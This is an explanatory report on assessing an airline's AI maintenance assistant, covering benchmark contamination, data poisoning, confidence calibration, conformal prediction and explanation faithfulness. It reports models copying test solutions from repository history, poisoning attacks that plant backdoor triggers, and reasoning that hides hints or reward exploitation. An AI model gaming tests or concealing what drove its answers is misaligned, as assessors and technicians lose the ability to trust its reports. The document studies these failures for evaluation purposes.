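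The flawed problems the audit found make up about 16% of the whole benchmark. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed", cites an earlier estimate that 5–10% of the problems contained errors. If none of the flawed problems could be solved honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and the leading model had already reached 80.9%. OpenAI did not estimate how many points each model gained from contamination, so nobody can subtract those points from the published scores.

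As a replacement, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, on which its probes had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. The best score on its public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Later in 2026 OpenAI audited that benchmark too, and in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* it estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws its recommendation. By then the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had dropped the test because some models had copied the solution from the project's own record of later changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. The models did this during the test, so clean training data would not have prevented it. Epoch AI guards against it in its own tests by deleting the later history and blocking network access.

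Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every published leaderboard should have an audit trail with audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leakage, and a second score on a cleaner subset of problems. A buyer could learn a lot from the gap between the two scores, although even the cleaner subset might contain undetected leaks.

The airline should write its own test questions and keep them off the internet. Running the test still sends every question to the provider, which could then train on them. OpenAI's California notice lists user data among its training sources. The airline therefore needs a contract that keeps its requests out of training. Because it has no obvious way to verify that the provider complies, it should also replace some questions before each new assessment.

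### A few bad documents among billions

In a poisoning attack, someone publishes text where a crawler is likely to collect it, in order to change the behaviour of a model trained on it. The attacker may want to create a backdoor, which leaves the model behaving normally until a chosen phrase appears in a request. Ordinary test questions would not contain the phrase, so they would not expose the backdoor.

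In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. A small and nearly constant number of poisoned documents was enough to attack every model, although the largest data set was more than 40 times the size of the smallest. They found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model. These results contradicted the earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to attack. The leading hosted models have far more than 13 billion weights, so applying the result to them is an extrapolation.

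This matters for an assessor who wants to check data by sampling. If an attack needed to poison 0.1% of all documents, a random sample of about 3,000 would have a 95% chance of containing at least one poisoned document, however big the data set was. If instead 200 poisoned documents are enough, a sample containing a fraction *f* of the data will miss all of them with probability (1 − *f*)²⁰⁰, so the assessor must sample about 1.5% of the data for the same 95% chance. That means reading about 1.5 million documents from a data set of 100 million, or 15 million from a data set of a billion.

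Even these numbers hold only if the reader would recognise a poisoned document, which might look like an ordinary web page with an odd phrase in it. Software can scan every document instead of a sample, but someone has to know what to search for. A sample is still useful for estimating common properties, such as the share of text in Portuguese or the proportion of duplicates, but it cannot show that the data contain nothing harmful.

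### Would open data solve the problem?

Secrecy is not the only difficulty, and the airline would not necessarily remove it by choosing an open model. Most models described as open come only with downloadable weights. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), none of 16 notable open releases included the full data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition. Some models are fully open. A Swiss public consortium has released a model with its data and training code, and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation, does the same for its OLMo models.

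The institute also offers a tool called OLMoTrace, which finds stretches of an OLMo model's answer that occur word for word in the training data and shows the documents that contain them. If the airline's assistant ran on OLMo and recommended 54 newton-metres, an engineer might discover within seconds that three forum posts used the same sentence, which would be a good lead for an investigation. The airline could also largely check for contamination by searching the training data for its own test questions.

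But the tool's developers caution that a match does not prove the model took its answer from that document. The same sentence might occur in many other places, or the model might have produced it by combining texts about other fittings. Finding no match proves even less, since the model could have learned the value from a table or a differently worded sentence.

Being able to search the training data does not show that the data are adequate. An engineer can find that 4,000 documents mention a landing gear without knowing whether those documents are correct, or whether 4,000 is enough for the model to learn from. Checking the whole collection is impractical, because reading three billion documents at one minute each would take 25,000 working years. Nobody has established how much text on a subject, and of what quality, a model needs before its answers reach a given error rate. The developer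 of the runway-sign classifier can at least declare 720 combinations and count the images in each. An assessor of an open language model can also count the data, but has no comparable list of combinations to check the counts against.

An open model may also perform worse than a closed one. If a closed model makes half as many dangerous errors in the airline's own test, the airline may reasonably prefer it, even though the assessor would know less about where the errors come from.

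### What providers could show instead

Providers give commercial reasons for secrecy. In its lawsuit against the California law, xAI argues that data sets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). It also told the court that developers spend significant time and money finding good data (Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing*, 2026). In March 2026 the court refused to suspend the law while the case continues. PPC Land reports that the court found xAI's trade-secret claim too abstract. xAI has appealed.

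Wan and colleagues note that copyright lawsuits also discourage companies from revealing what data they used, and that Anthropic settled one for $1.5 billion. Training data can contain private information about people who never agreed to its publication. These are serious reasons not to publish everything, but weaker reasons to refuse a single auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement. IBM earned every point in the index for the acquisition and properties of its data, including one for giving a third party direct access, so at least some companies can apparently do this.

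Shen and colleagues distinguish several levels of access between a public description and the release of everything. Applied to the airline's assistant, they would allow roughly the following:

| Access | What an assessor could check | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Public description | Collection dates and broad kinds of source | Whether the description is accurate |
| Yes-or-no queries about particular documents | Whether a test question or an outdated manual is in the data | Reworded copies, and anything the assessor did not think to ask about |
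| A sample of the data | Typical quality, format and language | Rare documents, including poisoned ones |
| Confidential access to all the data | Overlap with tests, coverage by subject, effects of filtering | Whether the data are sufficient for the airline's use |

The yes-or-no queries look like the best option for a deployer, because the provider would reveal very little and the airline could still check the condition its whole test depends on. The provider would need to report close matches as well as exact ones, and agree to keep the questions out of later training. Full confidential access would suit a specialist auditor better than an airline. One audit could serve many customers, since much of the work would be the same for each.

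An auditor would still have to establish that the disclosed data are the data that trained the model. Shen and colleagues divide this into two checks. An auditor can test whether the provider used a disclosed document by comparing the probability the model assigns to it with the probability it assigns to similar text from outside the training data. Testing whether the provider disclosed everything is much harder, because the auditor has to guess which missing documents to look for.

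A developer may omit information about its training data because it does not have it. In 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data-protection regulator, reported on ten of the largest developers and found that many did not sufficiently understand whether their training data contained personal information, according to National Law Review's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Compliance of Generative AI Foundation Model*. A developer that does not know this may also be unable to tell an auditor whether its data contain a superseded torque value.

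## Does a confidence score show how likely an answer is to be true?

The airline can seldom find out whether its assistant learned from an outdated manual, so it would help if the assistant flagged its own doubtful answers. Many systems give each answer a confidence score, which is meant to be the probability that the answer is right. If the airline could trust the scores, its software could show technicians every answer scored above 0.999 and send the rest to an engineer. For that to work, answers with a given score must be right as often as the score implies, and wrong answers must get lower scores than right ones. Scores often meet only one of these conditions.

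### How to measure a score

Confidence scores are calibrated when they match accuracy, so that answers scored 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. Suppose experts mark 200 of the assistant's answers. Of 100 answers scored 0.95, 80 are right, and of 100 scored 0.6, 60 are right. The 0.6 scores are calibrated, but the 0.95 scores are too high by 0.15.

The usual summary is the expected calibration error. A tester sorts the answers into groups with similar scores, finds the gap between the average score and the accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to the size of the groups:

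½ × |0.95 − 0.80| + ½ × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.075

The result can change if the tester draws the groups differently. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore ranks models by the Brier score, which needs no groups. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so a lower Brier score is better.

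| Score | Outcome | Answers | Squared difference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Right | 80 | 0.0025 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | Wrong | 20 | 0.9025 | 18.05 |
| 0.60 | Right | 60 | 0.16 | 9.60 |
| 0.60 | Wrong | 40 | 0.36 | 14.40 |

The totals add up to 42.25, and dividing by 200 gives a Brier score of about 0.211. The 20 confident errors account for more than two-fifths of it. The expected Brier score is lowest when every confidence score equals the real chance of being right, so exaggerated confidence doesn't improve it. But miscalibration contributes only 0.011 in this example. The other 0.200 would remain if the airline corrected 0.95 to 0.80, because right and wrong answers would still share the same confidence scores.

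Suppose another assistant gives the same 200 answers and scores them all 0.7. Since 140 are right, its calibration error is zero. Its Brier score is 0.210, slightly better than before, but its scores don't help anyone decide which answers to check. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, warn about such constant scores and also report AUROC, which measures how well scores separate right answers from wrong ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for the constant scores, about 0.62 for the original ones and 1 for perfect separation.

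The airline can correct poor calibration without changing the assistant. Once it knows that answers scored 0.95 are right 80% of the time, its software can display 0.80 instead. It can't correct poor separation this way, because relabelling the scores never moves a wrong answer below a right one. An assistant that is right 99.5% of the time and gives every answer a score of 0.995 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help find the one answer in 200 that is wrong.

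### Where the scores come from

The score that takes the least extra computation uses the probabilities the model already computes for each token. Multiplying them together gives the probability that the model would produce exactly that text. The result depends on the wording, and several wordings can state the same fact. If the model would write "40 Nm" with probability 0.65 and "forty newton-metres" with probability 0.30, neither score is high, although the model would give that torque 95% of the time. A wrong value can also get a high score if it appeared often in the training data.

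Token probabilities are harder to interpret when a model writes out its reasoning before answering. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) points out that once the reasoning contains "therefore the answer should be: C", the model will give C a high probability whether or not C is right. The probability then mostly measures how reliably the model repeats its own conclusion. Many providers also withhold token probabilities from customers.

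A deployer can instead ask the model to state its confidence, which works with any hosted model. But the model generates "95%" by predicting tokens, like any other text, and does not calculate the figure from a record of past errors. Wang and colleagues collected ten answers per question from three open models on a set of training problems. Fewer than 5% of the answers had a stated confidence below 0.5, and the scores clustered at a few high values even for wrong answers.

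Michael and colleagues compared stated confidence with token probabilities for GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3.1. The calibration errors were similar, though stated confidence was often slightly better calibrated. The token probabilities tended to be higher.

Agreement between repeated answers provides a third kind of score. The software asks the same question several times, with sampling switched on, and groups the answers by meaning. In OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), the Oxford research group behind one such method introduces it as a way to detect some kinds of hallucination. In a simple version, if a share *pᵢ* of the answers has meaning *i*, the semantic entropy is

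*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*

If all ten answers give 40 newton-metres, the entropy is 0. If nine give 40 and one gives 54, it is about 0.33. If five give 40, three give 45 and two give 54, it is about 1.03. Because the software compares meanings, "40 Nm" and "forty newton-metres" count as the same answer, which avoids the problem with token probabilities. The airline has to pay for ten answers instead of one, plus the comparison. It also can't use the repeatable settings that an investigator would want, because an assistant that always gives the same answer would always have an entropy of 0.

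Entropy is also 0 if all ten answers give the wrong torque, 54. Farquhar, one of the researchers, acknowledged this limit when the University of Oxford (2024) announced the method, and added that the most dangerous failures are confident and systematic. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent if the model's answer at temperature zero is wrong and 15 further sampled answers all mean the same thing. Agreement measures how stable an answer is, and a model that learned the wrong torque from its training data may give it very consistently.

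Different confidence scores can disagree about the same text. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) estimated confidence at each step of several models' written reasoning from token probabilities, from internal activations (the numbers a model computes while processing text) and from agreement between resampled steps. One model, QwQ-32B, got 86.9% of a set of olympiad mathematics problems right but only 11.2% of a set of expert questions. Between the two sets, its average confidence fell from 0.80 to 0.61 based on token probabilities, from 0.89 to 0.82 based on activations, and from 0.79 to 0.70 based on agreement. These scores apply to reasoning steps, so they need not equal the accuracy of the final answers. Still, an airline relying on any of them to flag unfamiliar questions would have had very little warning.

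### Why scores depart from the truth

For some facts, the text used in pre-training provides too little evidence. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove a lower bound on the resulting errors, even when every statement in the training data is true. They imagine a quiz in which half the items are valid statements from the same source as the training data and half are random plausible falsehoods. Any language model can take the quiz if the examiner counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a fixed cutoff. A model that rarely generates falsehoods would do well, so a model that does badly must generate many:

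error rate ≥ 2 × (quiz error rate) − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

Here |*V*| is the number of valid statements and |*E*| the number of plausible false ones. Their ratio is small for birthdays, because each person has 364 wrong dates. The last term, *δ*, measures miscalibration by comparing how often the model's own text exceeds the cutoff with how often real text does. Pre-training tends to make *δ* small. For birthdays missing from the training data, nobody could do much better than chance on the quiz, so a calibrated model that states such birthdays must often be wrong.

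A related result applies to arbitrary facts that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of the birthday facts appear exactly once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pre-training. A torque value published in a single service bulletin is probably more like such a birthday than like the capital of France, which appears many times. A finished product could avoid these errors by answering only from a database and otherwise replying "I don't know", but its probabilities would no longer match those of ordinary text.

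Post-training changes the probabilities again. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's 2023 measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The pre-trained model's probabilities matched its accuracy well, but they matched less well after reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred outputs. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had already described post-training as reducing hallucinations but worsening calibration. Michael and colleagues suggest that if human raters prefer answers that sound assured, this training may also teach models to state higher confidence.

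Benchmarks also reward guessing. Most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that says "I don't know" when unsure. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, more than three-quarters of the answers from OpenAI's o4-mini were wrong, but its accuracy was slightly higher than GPT-5-mini's. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

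Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how the test penalises errors. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs *L* points and "I don't know" earns 0, then answering pays only when the chance *p* of being right satisfies

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L* > 0, which means *p* > *L*/(1 + *L*)

If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 9 and declining scores 0, a model should answer only if it is more than 90% likely to be right. Researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 this way on 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The models declined more often as the penalty for a wrong answer rose, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative total scores, so each would have done better by declining every question.

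They acknowledge that people rarely state a penalty in ordinary use. The airline could easily state one, because its software writes part of every request. If it judges that one dangerous answer does as much harm as 999 good answers do good, it should set *L* to 999 and ask for answers only above 99.9% confidence. Since these models were already overconfident with a penalty of 3, the airline could not assume that they would keep to such a strict threshold.

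### What the 2026 studies measured

ConfidenceBench tests whether stated confidence is informative on questions that models are unlikely to have seen. Its 200 private multiple-choice questions cover spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, the exact words of well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk on a particular day. Fifteen models answered every question three times, each time choosing one of four options and stating a probability. Guessing at random and always stating 25% would give an expected Brier score of 0.1875.

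Five of the 15 models did worse than that. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both scoring 0.103, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model is not the best calibrated, but their example is weak because the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, tied for the best score to three decimal places. Better evidence is that several reasonably accurate models did worse than the random baseline.

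The best confidence scores help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82.7% of the questions right, and if it had stated 82.7% confidence every time, its Brier score would have been 0.143 instead of 0.103. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, got only 70.5% right but had a Brier score of 0.105. A buyer can't infer calibration from a model's release date, because Flash-Lite was among the newest models tested. Larger models in the same family did better, and GPT-5 generally did better with more reasoning effort. The airline's questions have free-text answers, so none of these scores would apply to them directly.

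Michael and colleagues recorded their analysis plan in advance (preregistration) and tested 11 models on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. The researchers designed a new set, LifeEval, to see how confidence changes with difficulty. A model is given a person's sex and minimum age, guesses the age at death, and states the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables give the true probability for every guess, so the researchers could make the task harder without changing its subject.

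| LifeEval | Chance of being right | Stated confidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five reasoning models, average | 54.2% | 53.5% | 0.037 |
| Six chat models, average | 52.8% | 66.5% | 0.150 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (best) | 53.8% | 53.4% | 0.025 |
| Claude Haiku 3 (worst) | 53.0% | 79.8% | 0.267 |

For the hardest guesses, which had to be within one year, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, while the true chance of being right was 9.6%. For the easiest, which had to be within 20 years, stated confidence averaged 80.5% and the true chance was 92.0%. Confidence changes less than accuracy does as a task gets harder, so overconfidence is greatest on the hardest questions. Psychologists have long known of this pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. A technician diagnosing an unusual fault would therefore tend to see the most inflated scores.

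The reasoning models were much better, and providers have since replaced most of the models in the study. But even the best calibration error, 0.025, is 25 times the airline's entire allowance for dangerous answers. The models also rounded their confidence as people do: on LifeEval, 91.4% of the chat models' figures and 61.1% of the reasoning models' figures were multiples of 5%. If a score moves straight from 95% to 100%, it can't show whether the failure rate is 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. LifeEval is an unusual task because its questions are about inherently uncertain events, whereas a torque value is either in the manual or not.

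### A better signal inside the model

A model may contain better information about its accuracy than the confidence it states. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) looked for this information in models with 7 or 8 billion weights from three open families. They asked each model questions without mentioning confidence, and fitted a weighted sum of its internal activations to predict how often it would answer each question correctly in 50 attempts. In one model, the predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with the actual success rates. They then asked only for a confidence rating and fitted a separate weighted sum to predict the number stated.

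Each set of weights can be treated as a direction in the space of activations. Two directions have a cosine similarity of 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. The similarity between the accuracy direction and the stated-confidence direction stayed below 0.04 throughout the model analysed in most detail, which is roughly what two unrelated directions would have in a space with thousands of dimensions. The angle alone doesn't prove that the two signals vary independently from question to question, but it fits the poor calibration of the stated numbers.

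Asking a model to solve a problem and rate its confidence in the same reply made its confidence a worse guide to accuracy. In a related comparison between high-confidence and high-accuracy cases, the similarity was as high as +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, and as low as −0.63 when it also solved the problem. This seems to conflict with LifeEval, where reasoning models were better calibrated. The most likely explanation is that Miao and Ungar studied small models without extensive reasoning training, so a deployer should test both ways of asking on its own model.

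Miao and Ungar also read the accuracy signal and adjusted the activations so that the model's stated confidence would match it. This improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. The technique requires access to the model's activations, which an airline renting a hosted model does not have. A provider could use it and offer customers the corrected score, though nobody has shown that it works as well on the largest models.

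Training can also help, but rewarding calibration does not automatically improve separation. Wang and colleagues found that one such method lowered a model's calibration error without raising its AUROC. This training reinforces confidence scores the model already produces, so a model that almost never states 30% provides almost no examples for training it to use that score correctly. They therefore first trained the model on examples spread across the whole range of confidence. Each example's target score was the average of two numbers: the share of 50 attempts at the question that succeeded, and a 1 or 0 for whether that particular answer was right. Across 16 benchmarks and five training methods, this improved both calibration and separation, with similar accuracy.

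### Answering only above a threshold

The airline could let the assistant answer only when its score exceeds a threshold, and otherwise refer the technician to the manual. In the 200-answer example, a threshold of 0.9 would leave 100 answers, of which 80 are right. The error rate among the answers shown would fall from 30% to 20%, but the technicians would lose 60 right answers. They would also be wrong to read a score of 0.95 as an error rate of 5%.

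Kalai and colleagues tested a simple version based on agreement. Each model answered each SimpleQA question twice and withheld its answer if it judged the two attempts inconsistent. The reported scores imply that Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers fell from about 28% of questions to 9%, while its right answers fell from 71% to 61%. GPT-5's wrong answers fell from about 44% to 14%, and its right answers from 49% to 42%. In the remaining errors, the model had judged its two attempts consistent.

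Errors like these can prevent the airline from reaching its target with an agreement score. Suppose the assistant would give 50 dangerous answers to 10,000 questions. In 35 cases its repeated answers disagree, and in the other 15 it gives the same wrong value every time. Even requiring complete agreement would still let those 15 through, or about 1 in 667. To reach 1 in 1,000, the airline would need another kind of check or a better model.

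An assistant that uses a confidence threshold can still pass the failure-free test. The airline would choose the threshold using one set of questions, keep it fixed, and then test the whole assistant on 2,995 new questions, counting a declined question as a pass. The argument would then rest on the test results, so the scores wouldn't need to be calibrated. The airline should also report the share of questions declined, because an assistant that declined every question would pass.

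### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a method for turning almost any score, even a badly calibrated one, into a statistical guarantee. Instead of a single answer, it produces a set of candidates that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Suppose the airline accepts a 5% error rate for a question with a short list of possible torques:

1. Collect 99 questions from real use, and have an expert identify the right answer to each. These are the calibration cases.
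2. For each case, subtract the model's score for the right answer from 1. A large result means that the model rated the truth poorly.
3. Sort the 99 results from smallest to largest and take the 95th as the cutoff. The position is (99 + 1) × 0.95, rounded up if necessary.
4. For a new question, calculate 1 minus the score for every candidate, and keep all those at or below the cutoff.

If the cutoff is 0.80 and the model gives 40, 45 and 54 newton-metres scores of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, subtracting each score from 1 gives 0.30, 0.75 and 0.95. The method keeps 40 and 45 because their results are below the cutoff. The technician can't use both torques, but does learn that the assistant's output doesn't settle which one is right.

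The guarantee holds if the new case comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, because its result is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The result therefore has at least a 95% chance of being no higher than the 95th smallest old result, in which case the method keeps the right answer. This is true even if the scores are poor, but poor scores lead to a high cutoff and long lists of candidates, which make the output less useful.

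The 95% is an average over both the calibration cases that the airline might have drawn and the questions asked. With 99 cases, there is about a 2.5% chance of drawing a set whose cutoff misses the right answer more than 10% of the time. The error rate can also vary between questions. If 90% of questions concern a common aircraft with an error rate of 1%, and 10% concern a new type with an error rate of 41%, the overall rate is 5%, which is little help to technicians working on the new type. The airline could calibrate separately for each aircraft type, but it would then need a full set of marked cases for each.

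Conformal prediction does not reduce the number of tests that the airline's target requires, either. For an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the formula needs at least 999 cases. With exactly 999, the cutoff is the largest result. With fewer, the required position lies beyond the end of the list, so the method has to keep every candidate. Even with 999 cases, there is a 37% chance that the airline's cutoff will exclude the right answer at a rate above 1 in 1,000. To be 95% confident that it does not, the airline would have to use the largest of 2,995 results, the same number that a plain failure-free test requires.

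### Removing doubtful claims from long answers

A maintenance answer usually contains several statements, and nobody can list every possible paragraph as a candidate. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) adapts the method by deleting claims. Software splits the answer into separate claims, scores each one, removes those below a threshold and joins the rest. For each calibration answer, an expert marks which claims are true, and the software finds the lowest threshold at and above which all the remaining claims are true. With 99 calibration answers and a 5% error level, the threshold for new answers is again the 95th smallest of the 99.

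They tried this with GPT-4 on 50 inputs from each of three data sets and marked the claims by hand. The best practical score counted how often a claim appeared in five other answers to the same question. For short biographies, the share of answers without a false claim rose from under a third to about 80%, but the method removed roughly half the claims. For questions that people had typed into Google, the share rose by about 15 percentage points when the method removed a quarter of the claims. They also repeatedly split each data set into halves for calibration and testing. The average results closely matched the targets, but individual splits varied with a standard deviation of about 9 points.

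This guarantee covers only whether the remaining claims are true, but the airline also needs the answer to be complete. Suppose an answer tells the technician to depressurise the hydraulic system, fit a new seal and tighten the fitting to 40 newton-metres. If the first instruction has a low score, the software removes it. The answer still counts as a success because the remaining claims are true, but a technician who followed it could be badly hurt. For procedures, the airline would do better to withhold the whole answer when any claim falls below the threshold. The method also counts an empty answer as correct.

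*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the technique in a setting closer to the maintenance assistant, where the model receives a reference text with each question. Supplying the text consistently improved the original answers. But when the factuality target was high, the filter often removed so much that the answer was empty or useless.

The guarantee also failed when the new cases differed from the calibration cases. The researchers calibrated one filter on claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to claims from another model. Factuality could then fall below the target, and it dropped sharply on mathematics problems. In another test they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones, and factuality fell sharply as the share of false claims rose. Adding the same share of false claims to the calibration cases brought factuality back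 to the target, but many more answers were empty. An airline would not know in advance what share to add. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) found in eight small models that even changing the temperature or the compression of the model's weights after calibration can make the guarantee unreliable.

Chen and colleagues found that small programs that check whether a reference text supports a claim worked as well as, or better than, asking a language model for a confidence score, with less than a hundredth of the computation. Such a checker could help the airline because it compares the answer with the manual instead of with the model's other answers. If the assistant gives 54 newton-metres every time and the retrieved passage gives 40, agreement between answers will not reveal the error, but a good checker should. Chen and colleagues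 assumed that the reference always contained the information needed to answer the question, so the airline would have to test its search software separately. If the search returned the passage for a different fitting, a checker could mark a wrong torque as fully supported.

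## What can an explanation prove to an assessor?

A checker that compares answers with the manual can catch a wrong torque value, but it doesn't show where the value came from. If the assistant recommends 54 newton-metres for a fitting that needs 40, the search software may have supplied the wrong passage, or the model may have ignored the right one and answered from its training. The airline would repair the two faults differently. An explanation could show which one occurred if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what produced the output. Finding out whether it is faithful takes an experiment, because a reader can judge only whether it sounds plausible.

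### Who needs an explanation?

A technician wants help judging one answer before tightening the fitting. An engineer wants to find the fault behind a bad answer, and an accident investigator wants to reconstruct why the assistant gave it. An assessor wants evidence for a general claim, for example that the assistant takes torque values only from the current manual.

Operational explainability is EASA's term for what end users need while they work. Development and post-operations explainability covers what engineers, certifiers and investigators need before and after operation. These specialists want far more detail about the model's inner workings, partly to establish how inputs cause outputs and where the model's limits lie. EASA's definition also requires suitable timing. The time available to read an explanation may range from ten seconds for the technician to months for the investigator.

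Even an unfaithful explanation can help the technician. If it points to the right page of the manual, the technician can check the value there. The assessor's general claim is harder to support because it covers answers nobody has seen yet. An explanation of one answer is evidence about the others only if the same mechanism produces them all.

### Which parts of the input mattered?

Input attribution scores each piece of the input for its effect on the output. The simplest method is to delete one piece at a time and measure how the output changes. Suppose the model answers 54 with probability 0.80. Without the retrieved passage the probability is 0.78, but without the part number it is 0.10. The answer seems to come from the model's training on that part rather than from the passage. An airline can run this test on a hosted model. If the service doesn't report probabilities, the airline can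 estimate them by repeating each request.

Deleting one part at a time gives misleading scores when two parts carry the same information. Suppose two passages both give 54, and the model answers 54 with probability 0.9 if it receives at least one of them and 0.1 if it receives neither. Deleting one passage changes nothing, so each gets a score of 0. Shapley values, a method from game theory, avoid this problem by adding the parts in every possible order and averaging what each one contributes. Whichever passage comes first adds 0.8 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.4. An input with 20 parts has more than a million combinations, so practical tools estimate the scores from a sample of them.

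Faster methods use gradients, which measure how much a small change in each input number affects the output. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested several of these methods on image classifiers by replacing the learned weights with random numbers. A faithful explanation should then change a lot, because the output no longer depends on anything the model learned. Some methods still highlighted almost the same parts of the image, mostly its edges.

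Even an accurate attribution doesn't show what the model did with the input. A retrieved passage can get a high attribution score whether the model copied the correct row of a torque table or the row above it.

### Does a citation show where the answer came from?

A citation can support an answer without having influenced it. For example, a model may answer "40 newton-metres" from memory and then cite a passage that happens to agree. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat et al., 2024) calls this post-rationalisation and reports that up to 57% of citations in its experiments were unfaithful.

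A supporting citation is enough for the technician, but the assessor needs to know whether the model used the cited passage, because the manufacturer may revise the value. If the value changed from 40 to 45, a model that answers from its training data would keep giving 40, possibly citing the page that now gives 45.

The airline can test this because it controls the passages. In a test copy of the manual, an engineer changes 40 to 43, updates any conversion into inch-pounds, and asks the question again. If the passage is not edited consistently, the model may reasonably treat the new value as a misprint. If the answer changes to 43, the model is using the passage, but if the assistant still answers 40 and cites the edited page, the citation is not faithful. If 299 randomly chosen edits all change the answers as expected, the airline can be 95% confident that the model fails to use fewer than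 1 in 100 passages of that kind.

The experiment provides unusually good evidence for a general claim. Reading 299 citations without editing anything would show only that the passages support the answers.

### Reasoning written before the answer

Many models now write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each new token depends on the text so far, so this reasoning can affect the answer, while an explanation written afterwards cannot. But the model also does a huge amount of calculation for every token, and none of it has to appear in the written reasoning.

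In 2025, Anthropic tested whether models' reasoning disclosed what had influenced their answers. Researchers asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a professor's opinion or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. If the hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so a detailed explanation was not necessarily a candid one. When training rewarded the models for exploiting hints, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

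Young repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to wrong answers. The hints changed 10,276 answers. Young measured acknowledgment of the hints in two ways. One used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other searched for telltale words and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models.

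| Model | Acknowledged, by Claude's judgement | Acknowledged, by word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3% | 66.5% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% |
| All 12 models | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The figures depend almost as much on the method of measurement as on the model. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first by one method and seventh by the other. The word search counts any mention of a professor, even if it is followed by a claim that the answer was reached independently. DeepSeek-R1's 74.8% is also far above the 39% that Anthropic measured. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model. An assessor therefore can't treat any of these figures as a fixed property of a model.

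How often models acknowledge a hint depends on the type of hint, and this matters for the airline too. By Claude's judgement, models acknowledged a supposedly stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, an expert's opinion 53.9%, and a reminder of their own earlier answer only 35.5%. A technician who types "I think it's 54, right?" is giving the assistant something like the expert's opinion. If this sways the assistant, its reasoning may contain a plausible calculation that happens to reach 54.

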